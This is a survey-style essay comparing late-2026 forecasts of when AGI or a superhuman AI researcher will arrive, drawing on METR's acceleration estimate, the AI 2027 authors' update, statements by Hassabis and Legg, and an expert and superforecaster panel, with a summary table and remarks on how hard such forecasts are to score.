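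METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use these figures to calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI.

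That is a large change to base on one assessment, especially as METR's range was wide and outsiders can't see most of its key evidence. The forecasters' simpler calculations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they also assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, their main model gives a later date than it does from the November figure alone.

The leaders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. *'It's Soon'*, in The Free Press Journal, reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. On 25 November, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has favoured a date around 2028 since at least 2011, six years before the transformer, so he didn't get that date by extrapolating from the transformer's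 success.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much more cautious. It has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that an AI system can outperform a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the tasks of every job that is mainly non-physical, for no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts.

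| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Todd, spring 2026 | Something like AGI | Three to four years on trend, one to two if progress accelerates |
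| Superforecasters on the panel, spring 2026 | The panel's definition of AGI | Median of 2047 |
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | The panel's definition of AGI | Median of 2050 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' date for a 50% chance of AGI would move to the late 2050s. But the panel answered before the summer's mathematical results and before METR's assessment, and its last short-run forecast had nearly been reached before the survey closed. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

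Some forecasts will be hard to score. The investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* ended its predictions in October with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, didn't define AGI. The same report scored its ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, so even its more specific predictions often took judgement to score.

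A single date can also hide a forecast with two peaks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes how some people inside the labs expected AGI either fairly soon or much later, because progress depended heavily on companies buying more and more chips, which they can't keep doing for long. Someone who gives AGI a 45% chance by 2030 and spreads the rest over the following decades has a median after 2030, even if they think 2028 is the most likely single year.
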